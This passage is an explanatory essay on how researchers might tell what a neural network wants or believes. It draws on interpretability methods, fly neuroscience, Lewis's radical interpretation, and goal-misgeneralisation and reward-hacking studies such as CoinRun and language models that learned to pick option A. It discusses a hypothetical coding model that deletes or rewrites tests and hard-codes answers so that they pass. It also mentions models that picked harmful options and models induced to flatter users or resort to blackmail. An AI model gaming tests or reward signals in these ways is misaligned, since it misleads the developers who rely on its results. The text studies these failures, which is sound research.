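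Perhaps we don't always need to choose one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Researchers who want to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. This is reasonable for the alarm, where both accounts would help an engineer fix it. It is riskier for a model that people will use in untested situations, where two explanations that have agreed so far may predict different behaviour.

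Researchers can also test their methods before trusting the results. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend asking how likely a method would be to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. Testing the method on untrained networks and networks with known designs can help answer this. The complicated maps and the autoencoder scores would both have failed by this standard. Passing would show that a method can reject a wrong explanation, but would not prove that an explanation is unique.

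### Explanation at several levels

Vilas and colleagues argue that researchers also need to explain a network at several levels and use each level to check the others. They adapt a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Marr's scheme with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it may add decimal digits and carry, or work in binary. At the implementation level, it may use gears or silicon.

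Vilas and colleagues use fact recall in a language model as an example. The computational description is that the model receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital of", and produces the missing item, "Paris". One possible algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, combines the scores, and picks the highest-scoring item. The model could look up each set of associations as if in a dictionary, where a pattern that recognises "France" retrieves a stored list of associations. Researchers have shown that certain layers of a language model can implement such a dictionary.

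These descriptions constrain one another. If the layers could not work as a dictionary, the description of the algorithm would have to change. If the model failed on facts that the algorithm should handle, the description above the algorithm would have to change too. Research at a single level can easily go wrong. For example, researchers had located layers that seemed to carry factual information, but changing those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers had found where something happened but not what operation took place there.

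They are also sceptical of explaining a system from its smallest parts up, and repeat a 2021 verdict that large brain-mapping projects had "overpromised and underdelivered". Fly connectomes have done better since then, but their best results still fit the argument for several levels of explanation, since Lappalainen and colleagues could not predict much about direction from the circuit's wiring without knowing that the circuit detects motion.

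More evidence from other levels could help us choose between the two explanations of an alarm. Suppose a larger alarm also switched on the lights whenever someone came in, whether or not it was armed, and one unit that combined "door open" with "movement" controlled both the lights and the siren. The intruder explanation would then be clearly better, because it would account for two behaviours with one step. This may also be why Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations in networks that performed several tasks.

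The approach works less well if researchers disagree about the computational level. Everyone agrees that a cash register adds, but deception in AI models is a harder case. He et al. apply the levels to it and find that researchers have mostly studied which parts of a model are involved. Fewer have asked what deception would mean for a model, or what purpose it would serve in the model's overall behaviour. If those questions aren't settled, the computational level can't do much to narrow the choice of algorithm.

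### Reading a goal from an algorithm

We can be unsure which algorithm a system uses without being unsure about its goal. A cash register adds whether it works in decimal or binary. Uncertainty about the algorithm matters for attributing a goal when the possible algorithms would lead to different outcomes.

The coding model could be an example. One possible algorithm works out what the program should do, writes it, and uses the tests as a check. Another works out what result each test expects and writes code to produce it. On ordinary tasks with sound tests, both could produce the same working program. If both also matched the model's activations and correctly predicted the effects of the researchers' interventions, nobody could tell from the mechanism whether the model was aiming at working code or only at passing tests. A researcher who found the first algorithm and stopped looking might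 cite its perfect score on both measures as evidence that the model was aiming at working code, the more reassuring goal.

The two algorithms would write different programs if a test were faulty, so such a case would distinguish them. A goal attribution based on what happens inside the model in that case would be much better supported than one based on whichever algorithm researchers found first.

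The intruder and breach explanations of the burglar alarm both predict every output and pass every interchange intervention. The intruder explanation suggests that the alarm believes someone has broken in, but the breach explanation includes no step that represents a person. Anyone who attributes that belief to the alarm therefore needs a reason beyond the intruder explanation's success on these tests.

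## Does the training objective tell us what a network wants?

The designer of a burglar alarm could tell us whether it was meant to detect intruders. Nobody designs the individual weights of a trained network, but its developers choose its training data and how to score its outputs. A network's training objective, the measure that training adjusts the weights to improve, is a sensible place to look for candidate goals. If developers scored the coding model by how many tests its programs passed, passing tests would be one candidate. But doing well on an objective doesn't prove that a network is pursuing it, since some networks that did well on theirs turned out to be pursuing something else.

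### A short recipe for a complicated network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code sets out the architecture (how the units are arranged), the learning rule (how training changes the weights) and the objective, and students can learn what all of it does. After training, the network has millions of weights that anyone can inspect, but nobody can say how the network uses them to tell a cat from a dog. Kording had found much the same with the microprocessor. He and Lillicrap suggest that neuroscientists should also ask how a brain learns to work instead of how it works.

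They argue that some skills have no short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to reduce Go to instructional books, with little success, because a player who has learned the few most useful rules still has a great deal to gain from the rest. A network that plays Go well has to contain all that detail, and a network that recognises objects has to contain many arbitrary facts about the world, such as that clowns often hold balloons. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for a person to follow.

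Since 2019, researchers have found short descriptions of some parts of networks, such as the 12-part circuit that closes a quotation. But closing a quotation is a simple task, closer to noughts and crosses than to Go. The training recipe also leaves out the data, which Simon and colleagues count as a separate ingredient and which nobody has managed to describe simply. The same 100 lines of code would produce very different networks if trained on photographs of animals than if trained on X-rays.

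A system's goal may be easy to state even when its method is not. We can't describe briefly how a Go program chooses its moves, but we can predict that it will try to win, which is what its training rewarded. Greg Wayne of DeepMind, quoted in the slides *Integrating Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, made the broader claim that an optimised network's computation is "more predictable from this cost function" than from its connections or activity. (A cost function is an objective that training is designed to minimise.) The model of the fly's motion vision gives this claim some support, since it predicted responses to direction well only after training on the task.

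### A brain contains its own teacher

Biologists have no training code for a fly, but its wiring may contain some of the equivalent information. Adam Marblestone, whose organisation Convergent Research supports cheaper brain mapping, discussed this in a December 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Citing Lillicrap and Kording, he said neuroscientists should describe the brain by its architecture, learning rules and objectives. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that developers know these things about a model because they built it, not because they worked them out from its weights, and he compared a connectome to the weights.

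Marblestone replied that a connectome would provide a huge number of constraints on theories of how the brain learns. It could show, for example, how many kinds of dopamine neuron there are, or whether the areas for sight and hearing connect to the front of the brain in the same way. He accepted that simply simulating a brain from its wiring would not reveal its learning algorithm.

Patel's comparison also leaves out a difference between brains and models. The program that calculates a model's rewards during training is separate from the weights, and a developer can release the weights without it. An animal learns throughout its life, so whatever produces its rewards has to remain physically present. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone writes that evolution built "a teacher inside the same brain". He adopts the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's theory that the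 brain has a part that learns and a mostly innate part that supplies rewards and other training signals.

The fly, for example, has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different part of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. A connectome can show where these signals go and which neurons drive each kind. If sugar-sensing neurons drive one kind, sugar is probably among the things that train the fly. A language model's weights contain no separate circuit that delivers a training signal, so there is nothing similar to examine. In mammals, tracing these signals is still a hope, because nobody has yet mapped the wiring of their reward circuits, as Marblestone and Payne note in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*.

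### Evolution's objective and the fly's goals

Knowing the objective that trained a system doesn't establish what the system wants. Natural selection favoured flies that left more offspring, but a fly seeks sugar and mates, and probably has no concept of descendants. People understand the concept, yet *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) observes that they tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Marblestone explains that rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach an animal much, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards, such as food and warmth.

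Similarly, training a language model favours weights that reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. The training program calculates the loss and adjusts the weights, so the model need not represent the loss. "Reduce the loss" therefore describes what training did to the model, and we would need separate evidence to show that it is also the model's goal.

The analogy with evolution probably exaggerates the problem. Evolution selected genomes and did not adjust the synapses of any individual fly. *Inner alignment in salt starved rats* compares the programmer who writes a reward function to the genes that wire an animal's brainstem. On this comparison, a model's training reward corresponds to the taste of sugar rather than to the number of offspring, and flies do seek sugar. But the reward and the goal can still differ, as they would if the larva from earlier were seeking the odour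 itself.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues showed this kind of gap in artificial networks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards certain outcomes and adjusts the network to make them more likely. Their agent played *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably.

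The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for the coin, but in every training level going right had earned just as much as seeking the coin.

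This failure can be hard to detect from scores alone, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A low score can be ambiguous too, because the agent may have become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this in agents trained to find cheese in a maze by also scoring them on reaching a corner, which was never rewarded. In mazes that separated the cheese from the corner, agents that did badly at reaching the cheese tended to do well at reaching the corner, so they could still navigate but went to the wrong place.

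The *CoinRun* agent's goal might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

The agent's network had a second output, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used these estimates to improve the actor, the part that chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who took these estimates as a measure of what the agent wanted would have expected it to stop at the wall. The same reward had therefore produced an actor that went right and a critic that gave its highest estimates at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

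The failure was fairly easy to prevent. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek it anywhere. These remedies work only if someone notices what the training levels have in common, which is harder when the training data are a large part of the internet.

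### Language models that learned to choose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tried something similar with small language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 maths problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. The reward for correctness went only to correct answers, but a model could earn it by choosing A without solving the problem.

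They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. After the biased training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the questions right, compared with 82 per cent when it was trained on shuffled answers. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept their high accuracy after the same biased training, so the training made the shortcut available but did not determine whether a model would use it.

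Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose the wrong option, usually A. A language model judge found correct reasoning with a wrong choice in 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found this mismatch in only 19 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both figures were much higher than after unbiased training.

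"Choose A" is a doubtful example of a goal. The *CoinRun* agent had to get past unfamiliar obstacles to reach the end of a level, whereas these models only had to write a letter, so a fixed habit would explain the result equally well. The habit spread beyond maths. When the researchers asked one model to choose between a harmful option and honest work, it picked the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when that option was labelled A, and never when it was labelled B. The test used only one question, sampled 50 times for each order, but swapping the options showed that the model was following the letter rather than the content.

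More training on shuffled answers did not always remove the habit of choosing A. Two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84 per cent of questions on other subjects. The correct answer could be any of the four options in their most recent stage of training, so someone who looked only at that stage would not have expected this.

### Predicting goals from the whole history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how earlier training affects later goals. They trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained 96 of them to find a second object. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

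The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents remained attracted to features of their first target even when the second target had none of them. If the two targets shared a feature, such as shape, agents became more attracted to it and learned to value the second target's other feature less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent preferred.

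Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and they report strong accuracy even for types of training the model had not seen. This is encouraging, though the mazes are far simpler than anything a language model deals with. Even simple generalisations may not carry over from one maze to another. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the colour but not the shape, 89 per cent of the time. The results differed even though both teams used similar types of network and the same training algorithm.

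We can see what a training history contributes by treating goal attribution as a problem in probability, as Langosco and colleagues do in their formal definition:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that a system has a particular goal, given some observed behaviour, is proportional to how likely that behaviour would be if the system had the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was before we observed the behaviour.

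Suppose a researcher thinks the *CoinRun* agent is equally likely to be after the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Both goals predict the same behaviour in the training levels, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many of those levels she watches. She then moves the coin to another spot within easy reach of the agent. Say an agent that wanted the coin would run past it by mistake 10 per cent of the time, and one that was heading right would run past it 90 per cent of the time. If the agent runs past the coin once, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is heading right. If it does so again in a second, independent trial, the odds are 81 to 1.

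The training history can suggest which goals to include and what odds to start with, but it can't replace these trials. The reward function refers only to the coin, so the researcher would have to look at the levels to think of "go right". Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour substitute goals that are easier to learn or can be achieved more often. In another of their games, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When they made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

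For the coding model, then, we would want to know whether any of the training tests were faulty, as well as that its developers rewarded passing them. If all the tests were sound, the rewards alone would give us little reason to favour either working code or passed tests as its goal. If some were faulty and the model earned rewards for passing them, we should start with higher odds that it aims only to pass tests.

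## Do complete physical facts settle what a system believes and wants?

Suppose researchers had the coding model's weights, its activations on any input, its full training history and unlimited time to test it. That still might not be enough to settle whether it wants working code or only passed tests. The philosopher David Lewis raised the same problem about a person in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means by his words.

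### The facts about Karl

Lewis's interpreter knows more than any laboratory could. She knows what every particle in Karl's body is doing, what has happened to him, and what he would do if things were different. But she starts with no facts about his mind. For example, she knows the path his fingers take across a piece of paper, but not that he is signing a cheque, because that depends partly on what he intends.

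Lewis assumed that the physical facts settle what Karl believes and desires, to the extent that anything does. If two people matched in every physical respect, including their histories, their beliefs could not differ. This doesn't explain how the physical facts settle the mental ones. For that, the interpreter needs principles that connect beliefs and desires to evidence and behaviour. Lewis proposed six, which he regarded as common sense about people:

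- Charity: Karl believes and desires roughly what the interpreter would in his place, given his evidence and upbringing.
- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the people he talks to to do the same.
- Generativity: the rules that give his sentences their meanings are finite and reasonably simple.
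- Manifestation: what he says normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret.
- The Triangle Principle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether the interpreter expresses them in his language or in hers.

Without such principles, even complete facts about behaviour allow absurd interpretations. Suppose Karl buys raw eel whenever he can. The interpreter could say that he loves eel and chooses what he likes best, or that he hates eel and always chooses what he likes least. Both accounts predict every purchase, and only Rationalisation rules out the second. She could also say that Karl wants to please the moon and believes that eating eel pleases it. That would make his purchases rational, so she needs Charity to rule it out, since nothing in his life has given him a reason for that belief.

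### One bus fare, two explanations

Lewis stated Rationalisation in terms of decision theory, in which a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the interpreter multiplies the value of each possible outcome by how probable the agent thinks it is, and adds the results.

Suppose Karl pays a bus fare of 3 to visit a market that might have eel. He might think the probability that it does is 0.8 and value eel at 5. The trip is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 to him, which is more than the fare. Or he might put the probability at 0.4 and value eel at 10, and 0.4 × 10 is also 4. Both explanations make the trip rational, as would any other probability and value whose product is more than 3.

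A different choice would separate them. To test what Karl wants, the interpreter could show him an eel, so that he has no doubt it is available, and offer to sell it for 7. He should refuse if he values eel at 5 and buy if he values it at 10. To test what he believes, she could offer him a bet that costs 3 and pays a fixed prize of 5 if the market has eel, so that the value he places on eel doesn't matter. If he puts the probability at 0.8, the bet is worth 4 and he should take it. If he puts it at 0.4, the bet is worth only 2 and he should refuse.

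Each test relies on a further assumption about his beliefs. If Karl refuses to pay 7, perhaps he values fresh eel at 10 but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that this one is fresh, which makes it worth 6. The interpreter could test that belief too, and so on. Real experimenters have to choose a few of these tests, but Lewis's interpreter doesn't have to run any, since her facts already include what Karl would do in each case.

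Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a theoretical result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that experimenters can design the agent's environments, and that the agent can see its whole environment, always acts in the best way for its goal and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, which is one reason they also look inside the model.

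### Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets us infer the third. Biologists can observe an animal's actions and already have a short list of its likely desires (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so they can concentrate on working out what it believes.

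In a hypothetical experiment, starved flies have to cross a bitter-tasting barrier. When they can detect sugar on the other side, they tolerate up to 10 units of bitterness to reach it. When the experimenter replaces the sugar with an odour that has sometimes accompanied sugar, they tolerate only 4. If sugar is still worth 10 units to them, they are treating the odour as indicating about a 40 per cent chance of sugar.

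This inference is only as reliable as the guess about desire. If the flies want the odour itself, as the larva described earlier might, the 4 could measure how much they like it rather than how likely they think sugar is. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that there is often considerable uncertainty about what animals believe.

Biologists can also use what they know about other flies, and Lewis later gave a reason to think this is legitimate. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he argued that what an individual believes depends partly on what the same internal states do in others of its kind. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. If a hardware state normally stores a particular number in that model, we would say that a defective calculator in the same state has still stored the number, even if the state no longer has its usual effects.

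A fly's kind is obvious, but a language model's kind might include every copy with the same weights or only the copies playing the same character. Lewis accepted that an individual's beliefs and desires would be indeterminate to the extent that different choices of kind gave conflicting answers.

Smith and colleagues say that we are often unsure of both what a language model believes and what it wants. Its apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and it may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So if an interpreter tells a model that eel costs 7, meaning only to test what it wants, she may change what it believes or what character it is playing.

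Karl can also give himself away by saying there is no eel at the market and then catching the bus. A model that only converses can contradict itself, but it has no separate actions to show which statement it believes, which is partly why deception is hard to label. The coding model is easier to interpret because it edits files as well as talking about them.

### Telling a model what to want

One solution is to supply the desires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models to make decisions with stated payoffs, much as the interpreter fixed the prize in Karl's bet. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked each model 16 questions about every case,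 some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision.

Several of the questions posed the same problem in different words. Suppose Smolin and Wilder tell the model that missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. If p is the probability of disease, the model should order the test when 2 × p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above one third. They could instead tell it to order the test when the probability is above 33 per cent, or offer it a bet at equivalent odds. A model with a settled degree of belief should give matching answers to all three versions.

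The researchers then tried to summarise each model's view of a case as a single number between 0 and 1. They inferred the number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and they remained accurate for wordings and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

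This is good evidence that something like a degree of belief underlies the best models' answers, at least to questions with two possible answers. But it reveals little about what the models want, because the researchers told them what to value. If the coding model's instructions said that a wrong program was twice as bad as a failed test, its choices might show how likely it thought a test was to be faulty, but not which of those outcomes it would care about without the instructions.

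### What counts as a belief or a desire?

Whether Smolin and Wilder's number is a belief also depends on what beliefs are. Philosophers disagree about this and about what to look for in a network.

On the representational view, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that has that content and functions as a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind hold some version of this view. A researcher who accepted it would search the coding model for a pattern of activations that represented "this test is faulty" and guided the model's edits as a belief would. To find a desire for working code, she would look for a state that represented working code and led the model to choose edits it expected to produce such code.

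With complete access to the model, including the ability to intervene on it, she could in principle establish which states it has and what they do. She would still need a theory of what makes a state stand for faulty tests instead of, say, tests with unusual names. Many philosophers think that the content of a state depends on its connections to the outside world. If they are right, she would also need facts about the model's environment.

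For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief or desire if attributing it is part of a good explanation of the system's behaviour as rational. They don't require any particular internal state. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, even though no component represents them. An interpretationist could still say that the program was trying to set up such an attack, but someone with the representational view would probably disagree.

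For an interpretationist, a system's behaviour determines what it believes and wants, though activations could help predict that behaviour. Since a model's weights fix its behaviour, complete access would in principle provide all the evidence. However, two interpretations may predict the behaviour equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that philosophers in this tradition have argued that there is never just one correct way to interpret someone. Smith and colleagues describe a man who says he has left his keycard at home. He might believe that he left it on the bed, in a coat pocket or just on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which he believes.

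Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, as when a compulsive thief's desires are so confused that no interpretation fits all the principles. But he refused to believe that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone showed him such a case, he wrote, it would only prove "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and offered no proof. The coding model could easily resemble the thief. If it objected to some faulty tests and quietly satisfied others, with no pattern that anyone could find, then "it wants working code" and "it wants to pass the tests" might each be partly right, and more data would not decide between them.

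Dispositional views are close to interpretationism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A researcher would examine how the network responds across a wide range of actual and possible situations. Complete access would show this in principle, though nobody can run every input. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. If he is right, researchers with complete access would also need a theory of which computations are conscious. On his view, a model that had all the other dispositions but no consciousness would be a borderline case of a believer.

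These views often agree in practice. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe characters in a simulated town, each built by connecting a language model to a written memory. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like. A stored sentence stated the goal, the behaviour was hard to explain without the goal, and the character was disposed to do many things that would make the party happen. An ordinary model has no such stored sentence, so the choice between views matters more.

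A connectome alone doesn't settle the matter on any of these views, because it contains neither activity nor behaviour.

### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look for a model's beliefs inside it. They point out that the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs work badly on a language model, because nobody can pay it for winning a bet and it might not care about money anyway. On the other hand, researchers can read and change its activations. They propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

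- Accuracy: when researchers decode the representation, the results are mostly correct on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
- Coherence: the results are consistent with one another. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
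- Use: the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, in deciding what to output.

Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella when it rains. If researchers changed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the model had been using the representation as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that accompanied truth in the original statements.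 Adding negations rules out only one such alternative. Researchers have to test probes on settled facts, and most settled facts are also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe could be detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

Some evidence also counts against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the activation pattern separating true from false statements could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence, partly because better methods might find a common pattern. They also admit that uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, and it would still have beliefs in some sense, though they would be very hard to read.

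The use condition raises the same problem as Karl's bus fare. Accurate beliefs help both a model that wants to tell the truth and a model that wants to deceive, but the two models will use them to produce different answers. Researchers who change a supposed belief therefore can't predict how the output should change unless they know something about what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example avoids this problem because the user has asked how to stay dry, and we assume the model is trying to help.

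It isn't clear that these conditions can be adapted to goals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion in language models. The evidence is strongest for use, because intervening on these representations changed how often models flattered users or resorted to blackmail. But accuracy has no direct equivalent for an emotion or, it seems, for a goal. Researchers can check the belief that Paris is in France against a map, but a desire for working code is neither true nor false.

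### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) updates Lewis's problem for AI. He replaces the physical facts about Karl with the computational facts about a model, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment. He points out that interpreting an AI system is more of a practical task than interpreting Karl, because researchers can obtain most of these facts.

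Chalmers named this research after propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Identifying the concepts that are active in a model doesn't show which attitudes it has. If features for "test" and "faulty" are both active in the coding model, it may be representing that the test is faulty or that the test isn't faulty. Even if we knew it was representing that the test is faulty, the model could believe this, be supposing it for the sake of argument, or be trying to make it true. Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

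To fill in such a log, researchers need a theory of how internal states get their content. Chalmers finds two ideas in most existing theories. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as a neuron that fires when an edge is present represents an edge. The second is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it. Probes rely on the first idea and interventions on the second. Researchers who trained a network on the board game Othello used probes to read from its activations which squares had black pieces. When they changed the activations for one square from "black" to "white", the network produced moves that suited the altered board, so the activations represented the board by both standards.

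Some critics would say that AI systems have no minds and so can't believe or want anything. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion of a goal that doesn't require a mind, so that even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This avoids the dispute, but saying the coding model has a goal in this sense tells us much less than saying a dog wants its ball. We would still have to find out how far the model would go to achieve that goal.

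Another objection is that the algorithm already explains everything the model does. Chalmers agrees that the algorithm may predict behaviour better, but thinks it may be too complicated for us to follow and may miss what different actions have in common. If the coding model deleted one test, rewrote another and hard-coded the answer to a third, an accurate description of the computations behind each action might not show that it did all three to get the tests to pass.

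Chalmers accepts that no existing method comes close to a complete log, and the methods are particularly weak on goals. A model's written reasoning can include goals, but it may be inaccurate or incomplete. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a feature for something like sycophancy may indicate only that the model is flattering someone, not that it has the goal of doing so. Probes work best for attitudes like belief, because researchers can label the training examples by checking the facts, such as which squares on a board have black pieces. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need examples from models whose goals they already knew.

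## What have experiments found when they looked for goals inside networks?

Researchers can't yet train a probe for goals in general, but they can study a system whose goal in one situation is fairly clear. A fly that keeps walking in one direction is probably trying to go that way, and a language model in a maze may have been given written instructions to reach a particular square. Researchers can then look for an internal signal that represents the target and test whether it guides behaviour. The most complete evidence so far comes from the fly, although researchers have far better access to AI models.

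### Four tests for a goal signal

Suppose someone sets a thermostat's dial to 20 degrees. The dial works as a goal signal because it passes four tests:

- Encoding: it represents the target even when the present state is different. If the room cools to 15 degrees, the dial still points to 20.
- Comparison: the system compares it with the present state and acts on the difference. The heating comes on because 15 is less than 20.
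- Redirection: changing the signal, and nothing else, changes where the system ends up. Turning the dial to 23 warms the room to 23.
- New starting points: the same signal leads to the same end from different beginnings. At a setting of 20, the room ends up at 20 whether it started at 10 or at 15.

Other parts of the heating system would pass only some of these tests. The thermometer reads 20 once the room is warm, but the reading drops when someone opens a window, so it fails the encoding test. Forcing the boiler on changes the temperature, but the room keeps getting hotter instead of settling at a target.

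Starting an animal facing different directions helps to distinguish a goal from a command to move. A command to turn left by 90° would leave the animal facing west if it started facing north, but east if it started facing south. A goal of heading west would make it turn left in the first case and right in the second.

A thermostat passes every test, so passing them shows only that a system has a goal in the broad sense Chalmers allows. The tests also don't show whether the target serves a further goal.

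### How a fly holds its course

The standard for judging the AI experiments is a fly study, *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The team fixed flies in place on a floating ball, in front of a curved screen showing a bright bar. When a fly turned, the bar moved as the sun would. Flies in this setup often pick a direction, apparently at random, and walk that way for hundreds of body lengths. The team recorded from a group of neurons called FC2, whose activity seemed to represent the chosen direction. They then used a laser to activate FC2 neurons at different locations, and the flies turned to walk in a new direction that depended on the location.

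A fly's goal matches its heading, the direction it is facing, for as long as it stays on course, so the researchers had to separate the two. They suddenly moved the bar by 90°, as if someone had spun the fly round. A patch of activity in the fly's compass neurons is known to follow its heading, and this patch moved by about 90°. A similar patch in the FC2 neurons stayed where it was, on average, and the fly turned back to its old direction. The team analysed only trials in which the fly clearly turned back, because in the others it might have changed its goal. That left a small sample for the FC2 neurons, 17 trials from seven flies.

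The team could predict the result of the laser experiment. The FC2 neurons lie in a row, and positions along the row stand for directions around a full circle, so activating two places about half a row apart should produce headings about 180° apart. The average difference was 166°. Flies reached these headings from various starting directions and took longer when they had further to turn. Control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch direction in this way.

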